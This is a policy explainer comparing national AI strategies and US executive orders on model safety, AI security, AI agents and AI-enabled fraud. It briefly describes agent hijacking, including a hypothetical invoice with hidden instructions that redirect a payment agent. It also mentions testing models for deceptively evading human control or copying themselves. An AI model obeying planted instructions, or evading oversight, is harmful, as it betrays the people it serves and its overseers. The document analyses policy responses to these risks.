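# AI Security and Model Safety in National AI Strategies, Including AI Agents and AI-Enabled Social Engineering

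## What a national AI strategy can promise about security and safety

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence (AI) across the economy and the state. Some governments call theirs an action plan or a basic plan. Governments have published these plans since 2017. Most of the text usually concerns growth, including research money, computing power, training, and the use of AI in companies and public offices. In most plans, governments also promise to keep AI models safe, secure AI systems, and protect citizens from people who misuse the technology.

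By November 2025, 24 of the 27 European Union member states had adopted a national AI strategy and the other three were working on theirs, according to *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) summarizes its survey. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which compares the contents of these strategies, lists dozens of countries that have one, including Argentina, Bangladesh and Kenya.

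The definition of a strategy is less settled. That comparison includes Israel, but EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) lists Israel as having a "standalone initiative" and no overall plan. Israel's own state comptroller led the audit, a joint study by twelve national audit offices. Six of the twelve countries (Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland) had approved a dedicated AI strategy, and Albania was drafting one. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had put AI goals into wider digital strategies. Lithuanian officials drafted a strategy in 2019, but the government never approved it and it never became a planning document.

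### Strategies, laws, orders and guidance

A government can use its AI strategy to ask developers to test AI models before release. A developer that declines breaks no rule, because a strategy binds nobody outside the government and, without an order or a budget behind it, few people inside. If parliament makes the same test a legal requirement, courts can enforce it, and a later government that opposes it needs the votes to repeal it.

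American presidents often use a faster tool, the executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, and their legal effect varies (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A valid order has the force of law until Congress, the courts or a later president undoes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one rule through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

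AI policy has followed the same pattern. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. A few days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set out a procedure for undoing what agencies had already done under the old order, as MeriTalk reported in *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. The new order also commissioned a strategy, giving the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto and the national security adviser 180 days to submit an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 Trump issued another order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which dealt with the most capable models.

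A government order can have limited effect even within the government. In September 2026 Trump told all agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers official communications, websites and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump also gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. American documents from late 2026 therefore use both terms for the same technology.

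A cybersecurity strategy covers all kinds of attacks on computers and networks, whether or not they involve AI, and usually belongs to a different office from the AI strategy. A promise about AI that is placed in the cybersecurity strategy can be delayed along with it. Britain's cybersecurity strategy was due by the end of 2025. Officials renamed it an action plan, came close to publishing it in July 2026, and postponed it amid the resignation of the prime minister, Keir Starmer. They then aimed for mid-November and later for 9 December, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*.

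Standards bodies write technical guidance for engineers and managers on how to do the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its guide, the Cyber AI Profile, in December 2025 and gave the public 45 days to comment. In November 2026 its staff were still reviewing the comments, according to the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. No company has to follow the profile, but guidance gains force when a law or contract refers to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that technical standards give concrete, measurable requirements that auditors can verify. National strategies mostly lack such requirements.

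### Four aims that plans run together

Governments tend to use the single word "safety" or "security" for several aims. Model safety means that an AI model avoids harmful behaviour, whether or not anyone is attacking it. AI security means protecting AI systems against theft, tampering and manipulation. Defence against AI-enabled attacks means protecting against attackers who use AI, including when they target computer systems that contain none. Protecting people from deception means that they can find out in time whether a message, voice or face is real, and have some remedy if they find out too late.

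Making a model behave safely, protecting it from theft, and protecting the public from AI-enabled fraud are separate goals, and success at one does little for the others. A spy may copy a model that behaves perfectly in tests, and a model that is well guarded against theft may still give dangerous advice. Neither safe behavior nor good security in one model stops a fraudster who runs somebody else's model in another country.

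Official and semi-official documents categorise AI security and safety differently. NIST divides its profile into securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks, with no separate heading for how a model behaves when nobody interferes with it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, separates attacks from an agent's own misbehaviour in an issue brief on AI agents. It treats hijacking as an attack and attributes misbehaviour to developers' lack of technical methods to guarantee reliable behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* makes clearer vocabulary one of its priority areas, so that different communities have enough common ground to discuss "AI security".

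An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with little human input, using tools such as email, code or payments. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop: it perceives its surroundings, makes a plan, acts through a tool, checks the result and learns from it. The same attack can therefore do more damage through an agent than through a simple chatbot, which only answers. The chatbot might produce a misleading paragraph, while the agent can run code without authorisation, leak data or take an irreversible action. An agent's small mistakes can also affect later steps, since each step builds on the earlier ones.

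In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models, stated in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that many agents are vulnerable to it. The centre's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that emails, websites and code repositories can carry such instructions. Agents are vulnerable because a language model takes in data and instructions as one stream of text and may mistake the data for instructions.

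In social engineering, an attacker deceives someone into giving up money, access or information. Phishing emails are the familiar form, and with AI a fraudster can tailor each one to its reader or clone a voice for a phone call. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that passes for a real person or event. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists high-quality phishing and deepfakes among the ways AI magnifies older kinds of attack.

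### One invoice, four kinds of provision

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent reads invoices, compares them with orders and schedules the transfers. An employee must approve any transfer above €10,000.

An AI agent that processes invoices might pay a bill twice or record a check that it never ran, even when every invoice is genuine. These are model safety failures because no attack caused them. The relevant provisions in a national strategy are tests of models before release, research on reliable behaviour and a duty to report incidents.

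If a criminal uses AI to forge an invoice that looks exactly like a regular supplier's, the attack is AI-enabled whether an AI agent or a clerk processes the invoice. The useful provisions against it belong to cyber defence and policing: warnings shared between banks and companies, money for investigators, and detection tools that a small firm can afford.

The invoice also carries hidden instructions. The agent follows them and replaces the supplier's bank details with the criminal's, which is a failure of AI security. A government could respond with security standards for agents, purchasing rules that keep badly secured agents out of public offices, or limits on what an agent may do alone. GAO's policy options for cybersecurity tools include human authorisation for consequential AI-initiated actions, and the same idea would suit payments.

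The furniture maker has such a limit, so the transfer to pay a €48,000 invoice waits for an employee's approval. A caller using a clone of the finance director's voice asks her to release the money before the end of the day, and she approves the transfer. Standards for agents would not have helped her. A duty on banks to delay or refund suspicious transfers might have helped, as might a duty on phone companies to block calls from faked numbers, or training staff to call back on a number they already know.

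The phone call is also an AI-enabled attack, so a single event can fall under more than one aim. A government that has considered only agents relies mainly on human approval to protect against a hijacked agent, and the cloned voice defeats that protection. Responsibility for the remedies is split among a testing institute, the police, a standards body, the finance ministry and the telephone regulator. A strategy can bring them together on paper, but each has its own law and budget.

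### Five questions for a provision

A provision is a passage in a plan that commits the government to something. A passage that only describes a concern is not a provision. Readers can judge how much a provision commits anyone to by asking five questions: who will act, by when, with what money, under what legal force, and how will anyone measure success?

Most of this comes from an older list. Yim (2004), in *Combating Terrorism*, reported to Congress on seven American national strategies from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO, Yim's employer, had found no accepted standard for a good strategy, so it drew up six desirable characteristics:

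- purpose, scope and methodology;
- a definition of the problem and an assessment of the risks;
- goals, activities and performance measures;
- resources and investments;
- roles and responsibilities;
- integration with other plans, and implementation.

All seven strategies partly covered goals and measures, but none fully covered resources or implementation. Yim's list has no separate heading for legal force. A list for AI should have one, because governments often make requests that companies may decline.

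A vague provision on the furniture maker's problem might read, "The government will work with partners to make AI agents secure and trustworthy." A precise one might read, "By 30 June 2027, the finance ministry will require, by regulation, a named employee to approve every transfer above €10,000 that an AI agent starts. By the same date, the ministry will begin giving the payments regulator €4 million a year to enforce the rule and publishing each year the sum that hijacked agents sent to criminals."

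| Question | Vague provision | Precise provision |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "The government" and unnamed partners | Finance ministry and payments regulator |
| By when? | No date | 30 June 2027 |
| With what money? | None | €4 million a year |
| Under what legal force? | None; partners may decline | A regulation that binds companies |
| How will anyone measure success? | No measure of "secure" or "trustworthy" | Yearly total of misdirected money |
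| Score | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A promise can get a full score for commitment and still be a bad idea. The precise rule would not have helped with the phone call. A €10,000 bill may also be routine for a wholesaler, and staff who approve forty a day will soon approve them out of habit.

Most real plans fall between the two, and governments answer some of the questions more readily than others. In EUROSAI's audit, about 90% of the countries that responded had given a specific authority overall responsibility for the strategy, but fewer than half reported a clearly defined AI budget. Many had numerical targets, but the auditors' examples cover graduates, training places and the share of small firms that use AI. On security, the auditors found strong awareness of the risks, especially data leaks and unauthorised access, but enforceable baseline practices were weaker.

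### Direction or detail

People who write strategies often hold that a strategy should set direction and leave the detail to laws, budgets and agencies. AI changes quickly, so a threshold that looks sensible now may be wrong within months. The office that drafts the strategy may also have no say over the budget. Yim, though critical, granted part of this, calling strategies "only starting points" for agencies' more detailed plans. Yim also granted that so much needed doing quickly after the 2001 attacks that even general statements had value. *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die* (da Mota, 2026) describes a recent example, the Canadian government's framework of October 2026, which leaves the detail to five later policies.

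The opposing view is that anything a strategy omits gets no owner and no budget. The same argument appears in the debate on Canada's AI strategy of June 2026. EUROSAI's auditors call funding "a decisive test of seriousness" and judge that strategies turn into action more effectively where ownership is clear. The judgement about ownership rests on twelve countries' answers to a questionnaire, and auditors are professionally inclined to reach it.

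American officials and auditors disagreed about this in the case of the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the strategy and its implementation plan together met four of the six characteristics but lacked full cost estimates and measures of outcomes. Staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge, replied that outcome measures were not realistic at that point and that costing the entire strategy was unrealistic. CyberScoop reported the office's broader defence, that performance measures do not really exist in cybersecurity. GAO offered ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, as a counterexample. The Treasury already collects figures on it and put the 2021 total at about $886 million, a number that a government trying to disrupt ransomware can track.

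The office then accepted the recommendation on measures but continued to resist the one on costs. It later said that budget guidance restricts what agencies may disclose about future years. That is a real constraint, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether an estimate is unpublished or was never made. Both recommendations were still open in August 2025.

The OECD found that most EU states fund AI through wider digital programmes or individual ministries, so a strategy without a budget line may still be funded. This also makes it difficult to isolate what a government spends on AI, and only a minority of member states publish evaluations or track progress against measurable indicators.

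The argument that a strategy need only set direction depends on later documents to supply the detail, and governments have a poor record of producing them. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that governments are better at setting direction than at implementation and monitoring, based on a 2026 study of digital government in 44 countries. According to da Mota, Canada's previous national security policy, from 2004, largely failed after the government changed two years later. A detailed policy can also be dropped, as Biden's AI order was. But an auditor can show that a government has dropped a precise provision by naming the office, date and sum attached to it. Nobody can do that for a vague promise, such as working with partners to make AI trustworthy.

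## From research funding to safety institutes, 2017 to 2024

The Canadian government announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, often called the world's first national AI strategy, in its March 2017 budget. It gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation, to build up AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Ministers mainly feared losing researchers to other countries. The programme aimed to train and keep more researchers, link the three centres, support a national research community, and study the economic, ethical, legal and policy implications of AI. None of these aims concerned secure systems, autonomous software or fraud.

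China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a much broader plan in July 2017, with goals up to 2030. It treated AI as a field of international competition in which China had to catch up. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the State Council also expected AI to disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

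The Chinese plan's passage on security supervision resembles an early outline of the later testing institutes. It calls for an early-warning system, test methods and indicators for AI products, and a shared platform for certifying their security. The State Council wanted the first AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would carry out the plan as a whole, but the security measures had no named agency or budget of their own. The growth targets were more exact, with the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

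DigiChina's text presents autonomy mostly as something to build. The State Council wanted important progress on autonomous intelligent systems by 2020, along with faster work on safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. The chapter on supporting measures calls for action against data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct, but does not mention fraud. Chinese regulators later wrote binding rules for parts of this field, including measures on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023.

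The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) gave more attention to long-term danger. Ministers promised to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. But their first concern was systems already in use, where they listed bias, unclear accountability, loss of privacy, and physical and financial harm. They also wanted developers to consider cyber security from the start.

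Within six months, officials were to set up "horizon scanning", a regular watch for new developments, to make the government more aware of AI safety. Over a year or more, they would work with defence staff, national security staff and researchers to learn how the public sector could reduce catastrophic risks. The Office for AI, a government policy team, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks. These actions had owners and rough dates, but they committed officials only to monitoring and studying risks and placed no requirements on developers.

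Since 2018, the UK government had held that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own sector, because its harms depend heavily on how it is used. By 2021 it acknowledged that some problems could fall into the gaps between regulators, and it promised a white paper, a formal policy proposal, for early 2022. Ministers published it in March 2023 and kept the sector approach. The foreword to the 2021 strategy mentions fraud as something AI helps to prevent, but none of the key actions listed in the summary deals with fraud or AI agents.

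### Chatbots, Bletchley and the first institutes

Sector regulators are suited to overseeing AI tools that do one job. A medical regulator, for example, can examine a system that reads X-rays. But OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write computer code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, and other companies soon offered similar chatbots. If the model behind a chatbot has a dangerous ability, it can appear in every product built on that model, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. This gave governments a reason to test models directly, preferably before release.

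Governments began by making requests of companies. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned deceptive content but made no commitment on fraud. They agreed to cooperate and meet again, but no country accepted an obligation with a deadline.

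The summit's more lasting result was a new kind of public body. Britain turned a task force it had founded earlier that year with £100 million into the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US government announced its own institute the same week, within NIST, the standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada that November with C$50 million over five years. The British and American institutes could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

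### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers immigration, civil rights and health care as well as safety. Its provisions on model safety, labelling and fraud varied greatly in how binding they were.

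| Subject | Who had to act | By when | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for red-teaming | NIST | 270 days | No |
| Reports on powerful models | Commerce Department | 90 days | Yes, under the Defense Production Act |
| Labelling of AI-made content | Commerce Department, then the White House budget office | Steps of 240, 180 and 180 days | No |
| Consumer fraud | Independent regulators, "encouraged" to consider it | No date | Only under existing law |

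None of the four came with a sum of money or a measure of success.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. NIST had to write guidelines to help developers red-team their own models for harmful output, unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse the system. It also had to extend existing guides on AI risk and secure software to cover generative AI, and it published both extensions in July 2024, around the deadline. Guidance from NIST's institute on the misuse of powerful models was still a draft when the order ended.

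The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious danger, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. The Commerce Department was to set the exact threshold. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

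A developer above the threshold had to report three kinds of information to the government:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until NIST had written its guidelines, the third item covered only tests that the company had already chosen to run. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The reporting section did not allow the government to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

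Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At full speed, a cluster at that minimum would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

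The order set out three stages for labelling AI-made content. First, the Commerce Department would report on ways to mark such content, detect it and trace its origin, including watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content. Then it would write guidance on the existing tools. Finally, the budget office would tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate what they published. The order did not require companies to label their own content. If every office had used all the time it was allowed, the last stage would have come in June 2025, 600 days after the order was signed and five months after Trump revoked it. Other governments later wrote labelling rules that bind companies.

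Fraud comes first in the order's opening list of harms to society, and Biden promised both to enforce existing consumer law and to enact suitable safeguards. The provisions behind this promise were weak. Most regulators with the relevant powers are independent agencies, which presidents have traditionally not commanded, so Biden "encouraged" them to consider using those powers. The order uses similar wording for the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator, on unwanted robocalls and text messages made worse by AI. The closest the order came to setting a task on fraud with a deadline was a Treasury report, published in March 2024, on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cyber risks. The order does not mention phishing or cloned voices.

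It does not mention AI agents either. The closest passages concern models that evade human control or copy themselves, and federal data that could help someone develop autonomous cyberattack tools.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Executive Order 14110 also called for a memorandum on AI in national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the US AI Safety Institute, which the order had not mentioned, a written list of duties and made it the companies' main point of contact in government for voluntary safety testing.

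Within 180 days the institute had to publish guidance for developers and seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could do such things. The institute had to report its findings to the president within 270 days and every year after that. The testing provision was easier to check than most of the 2023 order because it specified an office, a number and a date. But it applied "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could refuse. Two developers cooperated, and by December 2024 the American and British institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

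Other agencies were assigned the work that required classified information. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how far a model could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. To protect American AI from foreign spies, intelligence officials had to identify the weak points in its supply chain. Each agency that used AI in national security systems needed a chief AI officer, a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, and guidance on which uses to prohibit.

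The Biden administration also defined "AI safety" and "AI security" separately, and counted deliberate misuse of a model as a safety matter. Models were now to be tested for autonomous behaviour, although the public text does not use the term "AI agent". Nor does it mention fraud. The closest provisions are a request for guidance on models misused to impersonate people, and possible research on detecting and labelling misleading videos and images. A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI.

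### Two measures lost in January 2025

In June 2022, Canada's government tried to put duties on AI companies into law by introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offences.

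AIDA also contained the most direct provision on fraud of this period, which would have criminalized making an AI system available with intent to defraud the public if the system then caused someone a substantial loss. The provision would have covered the supplier of a purpose-built fraud tool, but hardly a criminal who used an ordinary chatbot to write phishing emails. The bill defined AI to include systems that work "autonomously or partly autonomously", but had no separate rules for agents.

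Civil society groups objected that the government had drafted AIDA without public consultation, left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and given enforcement to the industry minister, whose job included promoting AI companies. Business critics feared vague duties and costs that American competitors would not face. The government replied that regulations could be updated as the technology changed more easily than a statute could. In late 2023 it proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose ones. The amendments addressed the complaint about vagueness but left enforcement with the government.

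The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which killed all unfinished government bills. This left developers of advanced generative systems with a voluntary code from September 2023. Canada did not release its next national strategy until June 2026.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, two weeks after AIDA lapsed. The revocation is item (ggg) in a long list in Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Senator Ted Cruz had said the draft order created barriers to innovation and presented them as safety measures, and technology trade groups made similar complaints. Some conservatives also thought that demanding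 reports on AI models abused the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence.

The objection about innovation was a weak description of the order's first effects, since the leading model of 2023 fell well below the reporting threshold. It was stronger as a warning about later rules, because the Commerce Department could change the threshold without asking Congress, and Biden had also told officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water.

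The review of past AI policy that Trump ordered on 23 January 2025 also covered the 2024 memorandum, since the Federal Register text includes every action taken under the revoked order. The memorandum's deadline for testing two models was still three months away. The American institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025. No federal reporting duty replaced the old one that year, and the administration published its own AI action plan in July.

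## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump used Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to remove what remained of Biden's AI policy and commission a replacement. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Where the law allowed, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's AI executive order that conflicted with this policy. The action plan was due within 180 days. The order provided no new money and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it depends on funding from Congress.

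The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, 181 days after Trump signed the order. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered the government's request for ideas for the plan, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction as the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. They describe a race for global dominance in AI and compare it with the space race.

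The plan has three pillars, all of which include actions on security and safety. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, open models, research and the use of AI in government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity, chips and cybersecurity. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, export controls and testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

Sources differ on how many actions the plan contains. NIST (2026) counts more than 90, of which more than 25 name NIST. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103. Curl, who sorted the actions by agency, counts roughly 125 to 150, depending on how shared tasks are treated.

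The plan's proposals do not bind companies. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes them as nonbinding policy goals, and CSET's analysts point out that the main ones are only proposals, limited to the tools of the federal government. Trump turned some of them into three executive orders on the same day, covering the political neutrality of language models that agencies buy, data centre construction, and exports. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that the neutrality order gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures. None of the orders covered the plan's security actions, which also have no timetable.

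### The security and safety actions

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio concede that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. They recommend a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), control (limits and checks that keep a model's behaviour within bounds) and robustness (helping models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The same subjects would get priority in a forthcoming national research plan, and academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems at a government hackathon. The stated motive is military, but this is the part of the plan closest to model safety.

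The actions on evaluation, the systematic testing of models, mostly aim to build up a profession. NIST would write guidelines so that federal agencies could test the systems they use. The energy department and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds, and the US centre would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan hints at regulation where it says that, over time, regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law. Another action would have NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation, of which only misinformation bears on protecting people from deception.

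"Secure-by-design" means that engineers build protection into a system from the start. The plan states that all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be secure by design and able to detect attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. However, the actions under this heading concern only the government's own AI, and none requires private operators, such as power companies, to meet these criteria. The Pentagon would refine its toolkits for responsible AI, and the Director of National Intelligence would publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

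The plan proposes sharing security information with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Companies in individual sectors already use such centres to exchange warnings about attacks. The department would also issue guidance for private companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies would share the AI flaws they knew about.

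The plan would extend existing cyber incident response procedures to AI. NIST would work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise its playbooks, which tell federal agencies what to do after a breach, to cover AI systems and require an agency's security chief to consult its AI chief.

The plan continues the national-security testing of the Biden years. The US centre would evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The rationale given is that American models lead the field, so the dangers found in them indicate what adversaries will soon have. The centre would also examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, the plan does not set a deadline or a minimum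 number of models to test.

The plan devotes a single action to protecting AI companies from theft. The Pentagon, Homeland Security, the US centre and the intelligence agencies would work with leading developers to help companies defend themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders. The plan sets no minimum level of protection and does not require companies to report anything. It is more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence use, which would get new technical standards and should withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states.

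Biosecurity is the exception to this reliance on cooperation. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Every institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen, and the plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House science office would also help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Research grants give the government leverage over laboratories that it lacks over most AI developers. However, it buys AI from several of the largest developers and could have made security a condition of purchase, as it did with neutrality in the order on political neutrality.

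| Action | Who acts? | By when? | With what money? | Legal force if carried out | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | DARPA, with the US centre and the National Science Foundation | No date | No sum | None for developers | None |
| Meetings on evaluation | US centre | At least twice a year | No sum | None | Number of meetings |
| AI assurance standard | Director of National Intelligence | No date | No sum | Intelligence agencies only | None |
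| Centre for sharing threat information | Homeland Security | No date | No sum | Voluntary for companies | None |
| Revised incident playbooks | CISA, by implication | No date | No sum | Federal agencies only | None |
| Tests of frontier models | US centre | No date | No sum | Voluntary for developers | None |
| Protection of AI companies against theft | Pentagon, Homeland Security, US centre, intelligence agencies | No date | No sum | Voluntary for companies | None |
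| Screening of DNA orders | No agency named | No date | No sum | Condition of federal research funding | None |

For most of these actions, the plan specifies only who should carry them out. Several call for the government to "invest", but the plan gives no amount for any of them. The screening rule has the most legal force, but it is the only action in the table without an agency to carry it out.

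### Agents and fraud in the text

The words "agent" and "agentic" do not occur in the plan. The closest passages mention autonomous drones and a Pentagon proving ground for "AI & Autonomous Systems". "Social engineering" occurs only in the phrase "social engineering agendas", which appears twice and refers to political slant in AI answers. The plan does not address phishing or cloned voices, and it uses the word "fraudulent" once, about people who order DNA. Its new actions on deepfakes concern fake evidence in legal proceedings.

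The government already knew about agent hijacking when it released the plan. The US centre had published its first experiments on the problem six months earlier, in January 2025, according to NIST. In November 2025, four months after the plan, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model as an attack agent. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign while people supervised, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

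The plan's actions refer to "AI systems", a term arguably broad enough to include agents. NIST's staff have read it that way, and count their tests of agent hijacking and a request for public comment on agent security towards the plan's action on the science of evaluation. The wording therefore allowed work on agents but did not require it. Homeland Security's guidance on AI vulnerabilities might help a company whose agent pays its bills and receives an invoice with hidden instructions, but the plan offers no help to an employee who hears a clone of her finance director's voice.

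### Praise, criticism and the case for voluntary standards

Security analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed much of the plan in reactions published the week of its release. Shaun Ee welcomed its recognition that American AI needs good security, because an enormous investment is worth little if China can steal or sabotage the result. Christopher Covino saw a chance to avoid repeating the mistake of ordinary software makers, who put features ahead of security for years. Joe O'Brien praised the threat-sharing centre as part of a "nervous system" for AI dangers. IAPS had recommended something similar in earlier work, so its staff were partly endorsing their own idea.

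They mostly questioned whether the plan would be carried out. Jenny Marron noted that Trump's three accompanying orders all promoted AI. Agencies had just lost staff and money and would have to prioritise, so work not required by an order could easily come last. Ee and O'Brien counted 17 mentions of the US centre in the plan, though the centre's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks before. Congress had not written the centre into law, and they argued that it needed adequate resources for all the work the plan assigned it.

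Other objections concerned the plan's content. Oscar Delaney thought the plan focused much more on foreign developers than on American ones, although unreleased models inside American companies are ahead of anything an adversary has. Delaney proposed legal protection for employees who report imminent dangers. Covino suggested a group, modelled on the government's arrangement for major cyber incidents, to coordinate the federal response when an AI incident hits several sectors at once. Oliver Guest and O'Brien thought the language of a race played down the danger that powerful AI outside anyone's control poses to both the United States and China. The two countries might have to agree on guardrails, for example to keep AI systems reasoning in language that people can read.

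State AI laws were another point of dispute. The administration wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. Cara Labrador of IAPS agreed with the aim of avoiding fifty different sets of rules, but argued that Congress should then pass federal safeguards, and that the federal government should not punish states for filling a gap it had left.

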